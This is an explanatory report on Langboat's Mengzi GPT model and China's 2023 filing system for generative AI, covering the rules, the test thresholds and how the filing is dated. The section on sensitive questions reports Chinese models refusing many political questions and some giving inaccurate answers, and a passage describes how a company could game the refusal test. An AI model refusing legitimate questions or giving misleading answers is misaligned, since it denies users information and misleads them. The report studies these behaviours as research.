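# Langboat's Mengzi model and China's filing system for generative AI

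## Langboat, its Mengzi models and the rules of 2023

Langboat Technology (澜舟科技) is a Beijing company that builds large language models, programs that learn to analyse and write text from large amounts of it. In December 2023 its model Mengzi GPT completed the filing (备案, bei'an) that China requires for generative AI services offered to the public. A company files a service by submitting it to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which accepts and lists it. English-language sources often call this "registration" or "approval". The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, had taken effect less than four months earlier, on 15 August 2023.

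### A company that sells to other companies

Zhou Ming, Langboat's founder and chief executive, worked for 21 years at Microsoft Research Asia, where he led research on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. His biography on Langboat's site, *Dr. Ming Zhou*, credits his group with engines behind Microsoft's translator and its chatbot XiaoIce. He left Microsoft at the end of 2020. Sinovation Ventures, Kai-Fu Lee's venture capital firm, then incubated Langboat, his language-model company, which opened in June 2021.

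Within about a year the company had raised three rounds, the third of nearly 100 million yuan, according to Sinovation Ventures' *Sinovation Incubated NLP Startup Langboat Completed Pre-A Financing*. Another round in March 2023 brought the total to several hundred million yuan, China Daily's *LangBoat completes Pre-A financing round* (2023) reported. Zhongguancun Science City led that round. Langboat describes it as a company funded by the Party committee and government of Haidian district, where Langboat has its office.

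Langboat's customers were businesses. It worked with the translation firm Transn, built a copywriting tool with a subsidiary of the data company DataStory, and signed cooperation agreements with Huawei Cloud and the financial information firm Hithink RoyalFlush. It sold its software as an online subscription or installed it on customers' own machines. Selling to businesses matters for the filing because the 2023 rules apply only to services the public can use.

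### From small models to Mengzi GPT

Mengzi is the Chinese name of the philosopher Mencius, and some English-language reports call the models "Mencius". *Mengzi* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the first four models, which were deliberately small and which Langboat released as open source in October 2021. Three had text encoders of 103 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the fourth had 220 million parameters in all. The team trained the base model on 300 gigabytes of Chinese text with 32 graphics cards. They hid 15% of the words in each passage and had the model restore them. They also experimented with side tasks such as labelling parts of speech.

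Langboat kept its Mengzi models small because of the cost of training. *孟子轻量化预训练模型*, a set of slides by Zhou Ming and Zhang Zhuosheng on "lightweight" models, puts that cost at $12,000 for BERT in 2018 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. According to the slides, eight graphics cards could adapt a base-size Mengzi model to a new field in about three days.

The small models did well on CLUE, a benchmark of Chinese language tasks. The 103-million-parameter model beat the similar-sized RoBERTa on eight of nine tasks, and a larger Mengzi with about one billion parameters outscored Pangu, a model with 200 billion, on seven. The second result somewhat overstates the model's ability, since Zhang and colleagues had tuned their entry with techniques they describe as aimed mainly at the leaderboard.

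Two of the four released models classified text and extracted facts from it, and one captioned and retrieved images. Only Mengzi-T5 wrote passages of text, such as news items or marketing copy, so rules about what a machine may write had little relevance to most of the models.

That changed in March 2023, when Langboat released the first version of Mengzi GPT, also called MChat. Sina Technology dates the public opening of the second version to January 2024. *Mengzi GPT*, Langboat's technical description, gives sizes of 1 billion, 10 billion and up to 100 billion parameters. It puts the training text at "tens of trillions" of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and lists web pages, online communities, news, books, and e-commerce and finance sites among the sources. Training had three stages: pre-training on raw text, fine-tuning on example answers, and alignment, which adjusts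 the model's behaviour towards what its makers want.

These figures come from the company and need some caution. Langboat's documentation for programmers, *孟子生成式大模型*, gives a ratio of about 1.33 characters per token. At three bytes per Chinese character, the 2021 figure of 300 gigabytes is roughly 75 billion tokens, so tens of trillions would be more than a hundredfold increase. Langboat does not break the total down by model, and the same page still has an older line about models of "10M to 1B parameters". The page also does not identify which size the company filed.

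Langboat also reports that Mengzi ranked first in August 2023 on C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions. Mengzi averaged 71.5, compared with 68.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4. On the hard questions, GPT-4 scored higher, with 54.9 to Mengzi's 48.8.

### Three layers of rules

By August 2023, a company that wanted to offer such a model to the public had to follow three sets of rules, each building on the last.

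The oldest set of rules governs recommendation algorithms, which decide what a user sees in a feed or a search result. It took effect on 1 March 2022. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) is an English translation. The rules created the algorithm filing, in which a company reports an algorithm to the CAC within ten working days of launching the service. Only services with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilization" must file.

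None of the three sets of rules defines that phrase. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, interprets it using a 2018 regulation. That regulation lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and similar services, plus any other channel through which the public can voice opinions or be moved to act. A chatbot that answers one person in private does not obviously belong on the list. But the lawyers advise companies to read the phrase broadly, because a service may meet the test simply by being open to unspecified users.

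The deep synthesis provisions followed in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for techniques that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, such as face-swapping. The provisions extended algorithm filing to these services and to the companies that supply the underlying technology. They require a security assessment for tools that generate or edit faces and voices, or that depict objects and scenes related to national security or the national image.

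The Interim Measures are the third layer and the first written specifically for generative AI. According to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 11 April 2023, and the comment period closed on 10 May. The CAC's official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), states that the CAC adopted the Measures at a meeting on 23 May and issued them on 10 July with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security, and the National Radio and Television Administration.

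### What the Interim Measures require

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The providers defined in Article 22 include anyone who offers the service through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. Langboat sells Mengzi GPT this way and bills by the token.

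Article 4 sets out the content duties. Providers and users must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate material that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security, harms the national image or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. They also must not generate violence, pornography or false and harmful information where other laws prohibit it. The article also requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination in training data and algorithms, to respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation, and to make output more accurate and reliable.

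Under Article 7, a provider training a model must use data and base models from lawful sources, must not infringe intellectual property, and needs consent or another legal ground to use personal information. It must also take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of its training data. The rule on base models matters especially to startups, since many build on a model that someone else has trained.

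Article 17, a single sentence, is the basis of the filing system. It requires providers of services with public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilization to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and complete the algorithm filing of 2022. The text does not mention by name the more demanding model filing that Mengzi GPT went through, in which officials test the model before launch. Within days of the Measures taking effect, 解 and 赵 noticed the loose wording on the security assessment and read it as a sign that the assessment might go beyond the 2018 regulation.

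Under Article 21, the authorities first apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If those laws do not cover a violation, the authorities may issue a warning or a public reprimand and order the provider to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they may order it to suspend the service. Crimes and public-order offences are handled under the existing laws for such offences.

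### What changed between draft and final text

The April draft was a good deal stricter, as the main differences show.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China; explicit exemption for everything else |
| Security assessment | Every public service, with submission to the CAC before launch | Services with public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilization |
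| Training data | Provider must guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to raise accuracy and reliability |
| Users | Must give their real identity | No such article |
| Prohibited output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Provider must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report; no fixed deadline |
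| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None in the Measures themselves |

For developers, the most important change was in scope. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translate the draft as covering "research, development, and use" of generative AI products. On that reading, the rules would have applied to a laboratory before it had any outside users. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. The final text settled the matter by expressly exempting those who develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展* (another Han Kun commentary), argue that the exemption greatly lightened the burden on companies still developing a model and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI internally.

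川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (a paper by a scholar at Kobe University), describes the revision as a sharp turn from control towards innovation. That is a fair description of the changes to scope and data quality, but the other changes loosened the rules less than they seem to. The political limits on content survived almost intact. Real-name rules can still apply to a provider through other regulations, as 段 and colleagues point out. The assessment duty was narrowed, but this changes little if officials read "public opinion attributes" broadly. The regulators also removed a small fine, at most about US$13,920 by the conversion in the Library of Congress' *China* summary. They kept the power to suspend a service, which could hurt a startup far more, though they deleted the words "or terminate" next to it, as the line-by-line comparison in Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*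 (2023) shows.

The limits of the exemption are unclear, and a company like Langboat is a borderline case. According to 解 and 赵, selling only to businesses does not by itself exempt a provider from the Measures. If the business customer uses the model to serve the public, for instance in a customer-service bot, regulators may well treat the service as public. A test version with enough users can also count as public. By this reasoning, a translation engine that a bank's staff use internally is exempt. The case for exempting Mengzi GPT was weak, because it was sold through an API and later opened for general use.

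### The app store removals

Two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed about a hundred apps with ChatGPT-style services from its Chinese app store, which showed the risk of offering a product without the required paperwork. The Han Kun lawyers, who do not name the company, date the announcement to 31 July 2023, while PYMNTS's *Apple Removes Generative AI Apps From China App Store* dates the removals to 1 August. Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* reports that one of the apps, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth among paid apps in China until that afternoon.

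Apple told the developers that their apps contained content illegal in China. It cited the deep synthesis provisions and a missing licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. That licence is separate from a CAC filing, so the removals were not an early use of the Interim Measures. They do show how quickly a private company could cut off a product's distribution. A firm that sells through contracts and an API, as Langboat did, depends less on an app store, and no Langboat product appears in press reports of the removals.

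Spark, the chatbot of the speech-technology company iFlytek, disappeared from Apple's China App Store with the other generative AI apps but was back within 12 hours, according to TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023). iFlytek told investors that the app had been updated. Baidu's Ernie Bot, which then admitted only users with an invitation code, stayed in the store throughout. A source close to the regulators told the Chinese outlet China Star Market that the remaining apps were likely to take a long time to return.

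## How a model filing works, from application to acceptance

A company that wants to put a chatbot online in China usually goes through two filings, one for the algorithm and one for the model, although Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to only one. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes both in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had experience of the process. According to these accounts, the algorithm filing is fairly easy and largely a formality, but the model filing is much harder, and officials can send a model back for more training.

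### The algorithm filing

A company submits its algorithm filing through a CAC website. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a 2023 guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, divides the work into three steps. The company first enters its own details and waits for CAC staff to approve them. It then describes the algorithm, and finally the product that uses it.

The first step includes a table that lists the department responsible for algorithm security and the company's rules for monitoring, emergencies, violations and ethics review. In the second step, the company uploads a self-assessment report on the algorithm's data, workflow and risks, along with a short description for the public.

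A firm that supplies technology to other firms files as a "technical supporter" and describes its support plan instead of a product. If it also offers its own product, it files twice. Bit Wise notes that Baidu, for example, has one filing for Ernie's consumer app and website and another for its business product. Because Langboat has an API, it could count as either a technical supporter or a product provider.

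By law the CAC has 30 working days to finish, but officials often ask for corrections, and 解 and 赵 say the process usually takes two to three months. Neither law firm describes any official testing of the algorithm.

### From the provincial office to Beijing

The Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes model filing step by step. The guide was written after Mengzi GPT's filing, since it links to a list that the CAC posted in April 2024, and it covers Guangdong province, while Langboat is in Beijing.

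1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, assesses its own model and sets up test accounts for officials.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs a technical safety test. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model, following the office's comments, and submits again.
4. If the model passes, the provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review.
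5. The central CAC issues a filing number and adds the model to a public list. If it rejects the application, the company has to file again from the start.

Bit Wise lists five attachments to the application. The first is the security self-assessment report, in which the company marks each official safety requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and gives evidence. The company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part all sign the report. In a small company, the legal representative can sign in two of these roles.

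The second attachment is the service agreement with users, which must warn them about intellectual property risks in generated content. The third is the set of data annotation rules, the instructions for the people who label training examples. These rules must separate labels that make the model more capable from labels that make it safer, and a reviewer has to approve every safety label. The last two attachments are a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The Guangzhou guide also lists a privacy policy.

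The test accounts come in two kinds, one with the company's extra content filters on and one without. Officials can use the second kind to see what the model itself writes, so a company can't rely on a filter to hide a model's bad output.

Accounts differ on who starts the process. Some of Bit Wise's sources described companies applying on their own initiative, while others said the process always begins with a CAC request after the algorithm filing. In Guangzhou, the company starts it.

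The sources also differ on who runs the tests. Some said that provincial offices test models themselves, and others said that these offices only pass documents to the central CAC. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other agencies. Bit Wise suggests that practice may vary by province, which would fit the Guangzhou guide, where both levels examine the model. There is no official information on what the tests contain, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content control is central. The process can involve several rounds of retraining.

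### The basic safety requirements

A published standard covers the tests that companies run themselves. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), on 11 October 2023. It published the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. The Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The main thresholds are the same in all three.

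Each version lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", largely the content that Article 4 of the Interim Measures already prohibits. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information. In the table, "clean" means free of all 31 risks.

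| Item | Minimum size or sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| All training data, human check | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| All training data, software check | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | At least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each form of discrimination |
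| General test questions | 2,000, of which the company draws 1,000 per check | At least 90% of answers clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, of which the company draws 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, of which the company draws 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The requirements are strictest for the 17 political ("core values") and discrimination risks. Each of these needs at least 50 general test questions, while each of the other risks needs at least 20. The keyword list and the set of questions the model should refuse have to cover only these 17. The keyword minimums for individual risks add up to 2,500, so a company chooses most of its list of 10,000 itself.

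### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a new model with the smallest permitted samples. Human reviewers find 912 clean answers to 1,000 general questions (91.2%), and the software checks give similar results, so the model passes that part. It also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), above the minimum of 285. But it fails because it refuses 24 of the 300 harmless questions (8%), and the limit is 15.

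The engineers then adjust the model to refuse less often. It now refuses only 12 of the harmless questions, or 4%, but it also refuses only 282 of the questions it should refuse, or 94%, so it fails again. After another round of training, it refuses 287 of the questions it should refuse and 14 of the harmless ones, and passes both tests.

The limit on harmless refusals stops a company from blocking every political topic. The harmless questions must cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. If a company spreads its questions evenly, a model that refuses every question on one subject will refuse about 23 out of 300 and fail.

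The company writes the questions, though, which creates a loophole. It could write 500 questions and include only the minimum 20 on its most delicate subject. A model that refused all 20 would refuse about 12 in a draw of 300, which is still within the limit. Refusals probably also help on the general test, since they contain no political or discriminatory content.

Passing these tests is not enough to complete a filing. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that companies run the tests on their own models, while officials test the models separately. Companies may hire an outside assessor, but almost none do. The tests don't require anyone to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer, so a model could pass and still give one when a user rephrases a question.

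The technology company NetEase reports that provincial offices often want higher scores than the standard requires. It recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has an interest in recommending more work. But a margin on the refusal rate makes sense, because a model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions on average would pass a test of 300 randomly drawn ones only a little more than half the time. At 97%, it would pass about 98% of the time.

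### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Only the October 2023 draft, a non-binding text released for comment, existed while Mengzi GPT was under review. It came out about two months before the filing was complete. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* reports that before October, companies and regulators had worked out what counted as safe enough through informal back-and-forth.

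| Subject | Draft, October 2023 | Document, February 2024 | National standard, in force November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment report | Covers every provision, before the company applies | Adds an overall result: requirements fully, partially or not met | Detailed assessment methods in an appendix "for reference" |
| Updates to keywords and questions | No fixed interval | Keywords weekly, questions monthly | Keywords weekly, questions monthly |
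| Third-party base model | Must have a filing | Must have a filing | No such rule |
| After a major model update | New assessment and new filing | New in-house assessment | New in-house assessment |
| Long-term dangers | Not mentioned | Deception, self-replication, malware, biological and chemical weapons | Not mentioned |

The rule on base models had the most direct consequences for startups. Under the draft, a company could not build on a model that had not been filed, which seemed to rule out foreign models such as Meta's Llama. The 2024 document kept a version of the rule. Some lawyers thought a model built on an unfiled one could still pass with enough additional training, Bit Wise reports. The final standard has no such clause.

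The 2024 document is also flexible. It only recommends sizes for the keyword list and question sets, and a company that misses a requirement can explain what it has done so far and how it plans to comply. The 2025 text has a higher status as a national standard, but it too is recommended and not legally binding. Its drafters include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Langboat is not listed as a drafter of either document.

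### How long a filing takes

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025. Review usually takes two to five months for a model that a company has trained or fine-tuned, and two to three months for a product that uses an existing model unchanged, though individual cases vary widely. Algorithm filing takes another two to three months, so a company that finishes it first could need four to eight months in total.

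These figures probably make the process look faster than it is, because the government publishes only successful filings. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a company can't really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again. Some companies may keep doing this for a long time without appearing in the registry.

The registry also doesn't show most model updates. Qian points out, for instance, that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry. A 2023 filing therefore reveals little about the version a company offers today.

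### Registration or licence?

Researchers disagree about whether the filing process amounts to registration or licensing. In China, a filing traditionally just creates a record. The government has long kept such records of construction projects, books and non-commercial websites, while commercial websites need a licence. Sheehan argues that with generative AI, regulators began to treat filing "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

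In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang also describes the original rule as a licensing requirement, but reports that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. She bases this on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023, the month Mengzi GPT completed its filing.

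The disagreement is about what happened after late 2023, and the procedure mostly supports Sheehan. The 2022 rules let a company launch first and file afterwards. But for a public generative model, officials get access before launch, test it and can delay its release until its answers satisfy them. Bit Wise's lawyers still described repeated official testing in mid-2024, and the later Guangzhou guide includes two levels of technical review, which suggests that filing is more than simple local registration.

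Zhang's description fits some parts of the system. The algorithm filing is close to a plain registration, and companies begin the model filing at a local office. Her interviewees may also have meant products that call another company's filed model, which now go through a lighter local registration, though she does not make that distinction. Her argument that the requirement did not stop the larger companies is better supported. Eleven firms, including Baidu and SenseTime, had permission to launch by 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect.

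For a startup with its own model, the filing works as a licence in practice. It differs from an ordinary licence in that the official test is secret and regulators may keep asking for changes without ever formally refusing the application.

### How Chinese models answer sensitive questions

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) measured how four Chinese and five American models responded to 145 political questions, in 100 separate conversations per model. The topics came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

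When the researchers asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Models tended to refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Censored Chinese training data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

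Some models also gave wrong answers instead of refusing, which a test that only counts refusals would miss. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. This is what we would expect if companies train their models to refuse some political questions and answer others, as they must under the safety requirements. But the 145 questions are not the official test set, so DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate doesn't mean it would miss the 95% threshold.

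The study can't prove that the filing rules caused the refusals. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the other Chinese models. Regulation could explain the difference, but so could ChatGLM's academic origins. Pan and Xu did not test Mengzi GPT.

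## How and when Mengzi GPT was filed

The public evidence for Mengzi GPT's filing is a code and two short statements. Langboat prints the code, Beijing-MengZiGPT-20231205, at the foot of its web pages. It states on its product page that it registered the model with the CAC by the end of 2023 and that the model is open to the public. TMTPost's *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) names Mengzi GPT among the models whose makers had announced a filing by the end of 2023. The article calls the company "Lanzhou Technology", which is the standard romanisation of 澜舟 but is easy to confuse with the city of Lanzhou.

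### Reading the code

The code seems to consist of a place, a model name and a date. A later Beijing code supports this reading. CNFOL's *“龙软时空大模型”通过生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) gives the number of a LongRuan model as "Beijing LongRuanShiKong 202606250249", in which the first eight digits form the date 25 June 2026. The last four may be a running number for the city. Beijing had 163 filed models by 11 November 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025), so it could plausibly have reached 249 by the following June. Mengzi's older code has no such number.

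Mengzi GPT appears to have completed its filing on 5 December 2023. This date is inferred, because Langboat and TMTPost give only the end of the year, and no dated company announcement or CAC notice for the model has been found. The official record to check it against is the list the CAC released on 2 April 2024. The list gives each model's name, filing entity, territory and registration number, according to DataGuidance's *CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services*.

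It is also unclear which event the date marks. CNFOL reported LongRuan's filing on 20 August 2026, eight weeks after the date in its code, as part of a batch that Beijing had recently published. The date therefore more likely marks the regulator's decision than an announcement, and the news about Mengzi may have come out some time after 5 December.

Langboat's product page has two more numbers, 110108396388101240013 and 110108396388101240021, under the English label "Network Information Security Record Number". They look like algorithm filings. The first six digits are the administrative code of Haidian district, where Langboat has its office. If the "24" before the last four digits stands for 2024, both came after the model filing, although companies usually file the algorithm first. Langboat may have filed these two for later products, or once as a supplier of technology and once as a provider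 of its own product. No algorithm filing from before December 2023 has been found. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* explains that the CAC keeps algorithms and models in two parallel registries, so a model's entry would not show whether its algorithm was filed earlier.

### The first rounds of approvals

In the first months, news of filings came out in clusters, which journalists called batches.

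| Date | Companies and models in press reports |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2023 | Baidu (Ernie Bot), ByteDance (Yunque), Zhipu AI (GLM), Baichuan, SenseTime (SenseChat), MiniMax (ABAB), Chinese Academy of Sciences (Zidong Taichu), Shanghai AI Laboratory (Intern) |
| 4 November 2023 | NetEase Youdao, Mianbi, Mobvoi, Kunlun, Meituan, Zhihu, Moonshot AI, Kingsoft Office, TAL Education, Qihoo 360, Ant Group |
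| By the end of 2023 | Langboat (Mengzi GPT), Alibaba (Quark), Shenyan (Yu Jing), Zhongke Wenge (Ya Yi) |
| Late January 2024 | Xiaomi, 4Paradigm, 01.AI, Boss Zhipin, Ainergy, ThreatBook, Frontis (two models), Xinyi, Effyic, Zhi Tech, Maimai, Zhaopin, iReader |

Sources disagree on how many models were in the first round. Yicai Global's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs* gives eight, while Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* gives 11. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* places five of the eight developers in Beijing and three in Shanghai, so the higher figure may include models from other provinces.

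TMTPost calls the January 2024 group of 14 models the third batch. Robson (2024), in *China approves 40 AI models in last six months*, follows the state-backed newspaper Securities Times in calling it the fourth, as does 21st Century Chronicle. The counts probably differ because TMTPost lists Mengzi GPT and the three other models from December without giving them a batch number. If they count as a batch, they are the third and the January group is the fourth. Nobody could check at the time because the government had not yet published a list of approved companies, as Neowin's *China approved over 40 AI models for public use since August 2023* noted. Reporters pieced the rounds together from company announcements and leaks.

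Unofficial counts missed about half of the models approved in 2023. TMTPost counted just over 40 approved models by late January 2024, and Blablová, in *Chinese LLMs Tracker*, counts 46. Subtracting the 14 approved in January leaves around 30 for 2023. But 伊藤 and 高口 (2024), in *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲*, a University of Tokyo discussion paper, found 117 models in the CAC's official April list, 55 of them dated 2024, which leaves 62 for 2023. The CAC later reported 302 filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025), which leaves 64 for 2023.

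Press reports of the approval rounds therefore missed about half of the first year's filings. TMTPost described January 14 as the largest number approved at once, but some 30 filings are unaccounted for, so December's round could easily have been larger. The four names in the table are probably only part of Mengzi's group.

### What 112 days can tell us

If the date in the code is right, Mengzi GPT was filed 112 days after the Interim Measures took effect and 96 days after the first approvals. Langboat's application date is not public, so these figures do not measure how long the official review took.

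Langboat could have applied before the Measures took effect. The first group of companies received approval only 16 days after that date, so they had almost certainly started the process earlier. If the process took the usual two to five months, Langboat would have started between early July and early October. It had a working model by 25 August, when it submitted Mengzi to the C-Eval exam benchmark, though nothing shows that this was the version it filed.

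The 96 days also don't show that Langboat was slower than Baidu or SenseTime. It may have applied later, gone through more corrections, or finished early and waited for other companies in its group. Size did not guarantee an early place. Yicai Global reported on 31 August that Alibaba's application for its Tongyi Qianwen model was still pending. Neither Langboat nor the CAC has published Mengzi's test results, the changes officials asked for, or the number of attempts.

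A Beijing white paper cited by TMTPost counted 254 Chinese companies and academic institutions with models of more than one billion parameters in October 2023, 122 of them in Beijing. Officials had accepted 62 to 64 models by the end of the year, so Langboat was roughly in the first quarter of the field to have a model accepted. The comparison is loose because some developers never meant to serve the public and a few companies filed more than one model.

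Mengzi GPT took about nine months from its first release in March 2023 to its filing, but the Interim Measures were not in force for the first five, so the time from release to filing is a poor measure of speed. Kai-Fu Lee, whose venture firm incubated Langboat, also founded 01.AI. That company released its model in November 2023, after the measures took effect, and had its approval within about three months, in January 2024.

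### Why a company that sells to businesses filed

Langboat sells mainly to companies, so the exemption in Article 2 might cover it, depending on how users access the model.

A chat page that anyone can open is a public service under the plain meaning of Article 2. The API probably is too. Customers call it with an access key, according to Langboat's documentation, but the key doesn't stop them from passing its answers on to the public. A general chatbot that writes articles on any subject would probably also meet Article 17's test of "public opinion attributes".

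A private installation at a bank is the clearest case of a service exempt from filing, provided only staff use it. Langboat reports, for instance, that its translation software made translators at the investment bank CICC 40% more efficient.

The position changes if the bank connects the same model to a chatbot for its customers, as 解 and 赵 warned. Langboat markets a customer-service product based on Mengzi GPT, so a bank could plausibly do this. According to the Guangzhou guide, the bank can use the lighter local registration if the chatbot directly calls a model that already has a filing. The requirement is less clear if the bank has adapted its own copy. Mercedes-Benz built its virtual assistant for China on ByteDance's Skylark model and still went through a full filing in 2025, in which Beijing recommended the model and national authorities reviewed it. The Beijing Municipal Government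 doesn't explain why registration was not enough. But a bank that retrained Mengzi on its own data and opened it to customers might well face the same procedure, even though Langboat had already filed the original.

It is less clear whether Article 2 covers downloadable weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The article covers the use of generative AI "to provide" content-generating services to the public, and a developer that posts a file provides no text or images until somebody else runs it. On that reading, Langboat would not need a filing to publish weights, but a company that downloaded them and put a chatbot online would. The wording of the Interim Measures favours this reading because the duties apply to services, although a free download arguably reaches the public more directly than most services do.

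The exemption may make little difference to how a downloadable model behaves. 伊藤 and 高口 asked eight downloadable Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama 50 sensitive questions in Chinese, three times each. After discarding unreadable output, they found that the Chinese models avoided 15.2% of the questions and Llama 0.16%. The researchers ran the models on their own machines, so no provider's online filter could have caused the difference. Developers had apparently trained the avoidance into the weights. This makes sense for a company that uses one model for both a public service and free release, since training a second model without the political restrictions would cost extra. The study did not include Mengzi.

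Companies in Langboat's position made different choices about filing. 伊藤 and 高口 point out that Huawei filed even though it sold its model only to enterprises, while Wudao, a large model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and MedPad, a diagnostic aid for doctors, were missing from the April 2024 list.

Langboat's product pages give no reason for the filing. The simplest explanation is that Langboat wanted to open Mengzi GPT to general users and sell it through an API, and needed the filing for both. It may also have filed for the sake of its business customers. China Daily reports that the CAC requires generative AI applications already on the market to display the model's name and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. A customer that wants to launch a public app on Mengzi therefore needs Langboat to have a number. According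 to MLex, 105 applications and features that used an already filed model completed local registration in 2024, so there was some demand for filed models.

### One code for several models

Langboat treats the filing as covering a family of models, much as the CAC's registry treats DeepSeek's. Its technology page puts one statement about the filing beside every size of Mengzi GPT, so the code doesn't show which size or sizes officials tested in 2023.

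The name in the code, MengZiGPT, limits what the 2023 filing can be taken to cover, since Langboat has other models that generate content. Langboat's *Open-Sourced Models* includes Guohua Diffusion, which makes images in the style of traditional Chinese painting, and Mengzi-GPT-neo-base, a separate model that continues texts or writes fiction. The filing probably doesn't cover an image generator. Langboat also uses models of the older BERT and T5 types in its extraction and translation products.

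Mengzi3, the next generation, appeared in 2024. Langboat's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists a base model with 13 billion parameters, last updated in April, and two models with 8 billion: a base model updated in June and a chat version updated in September. By then the safety requirements no longer called for a new filing after a major update, only a new in-house assessment, so Langboat could have moved its public service to Mengzi3 and kept its old filing code. Whether it made the switch or carried out the assessment is not public.

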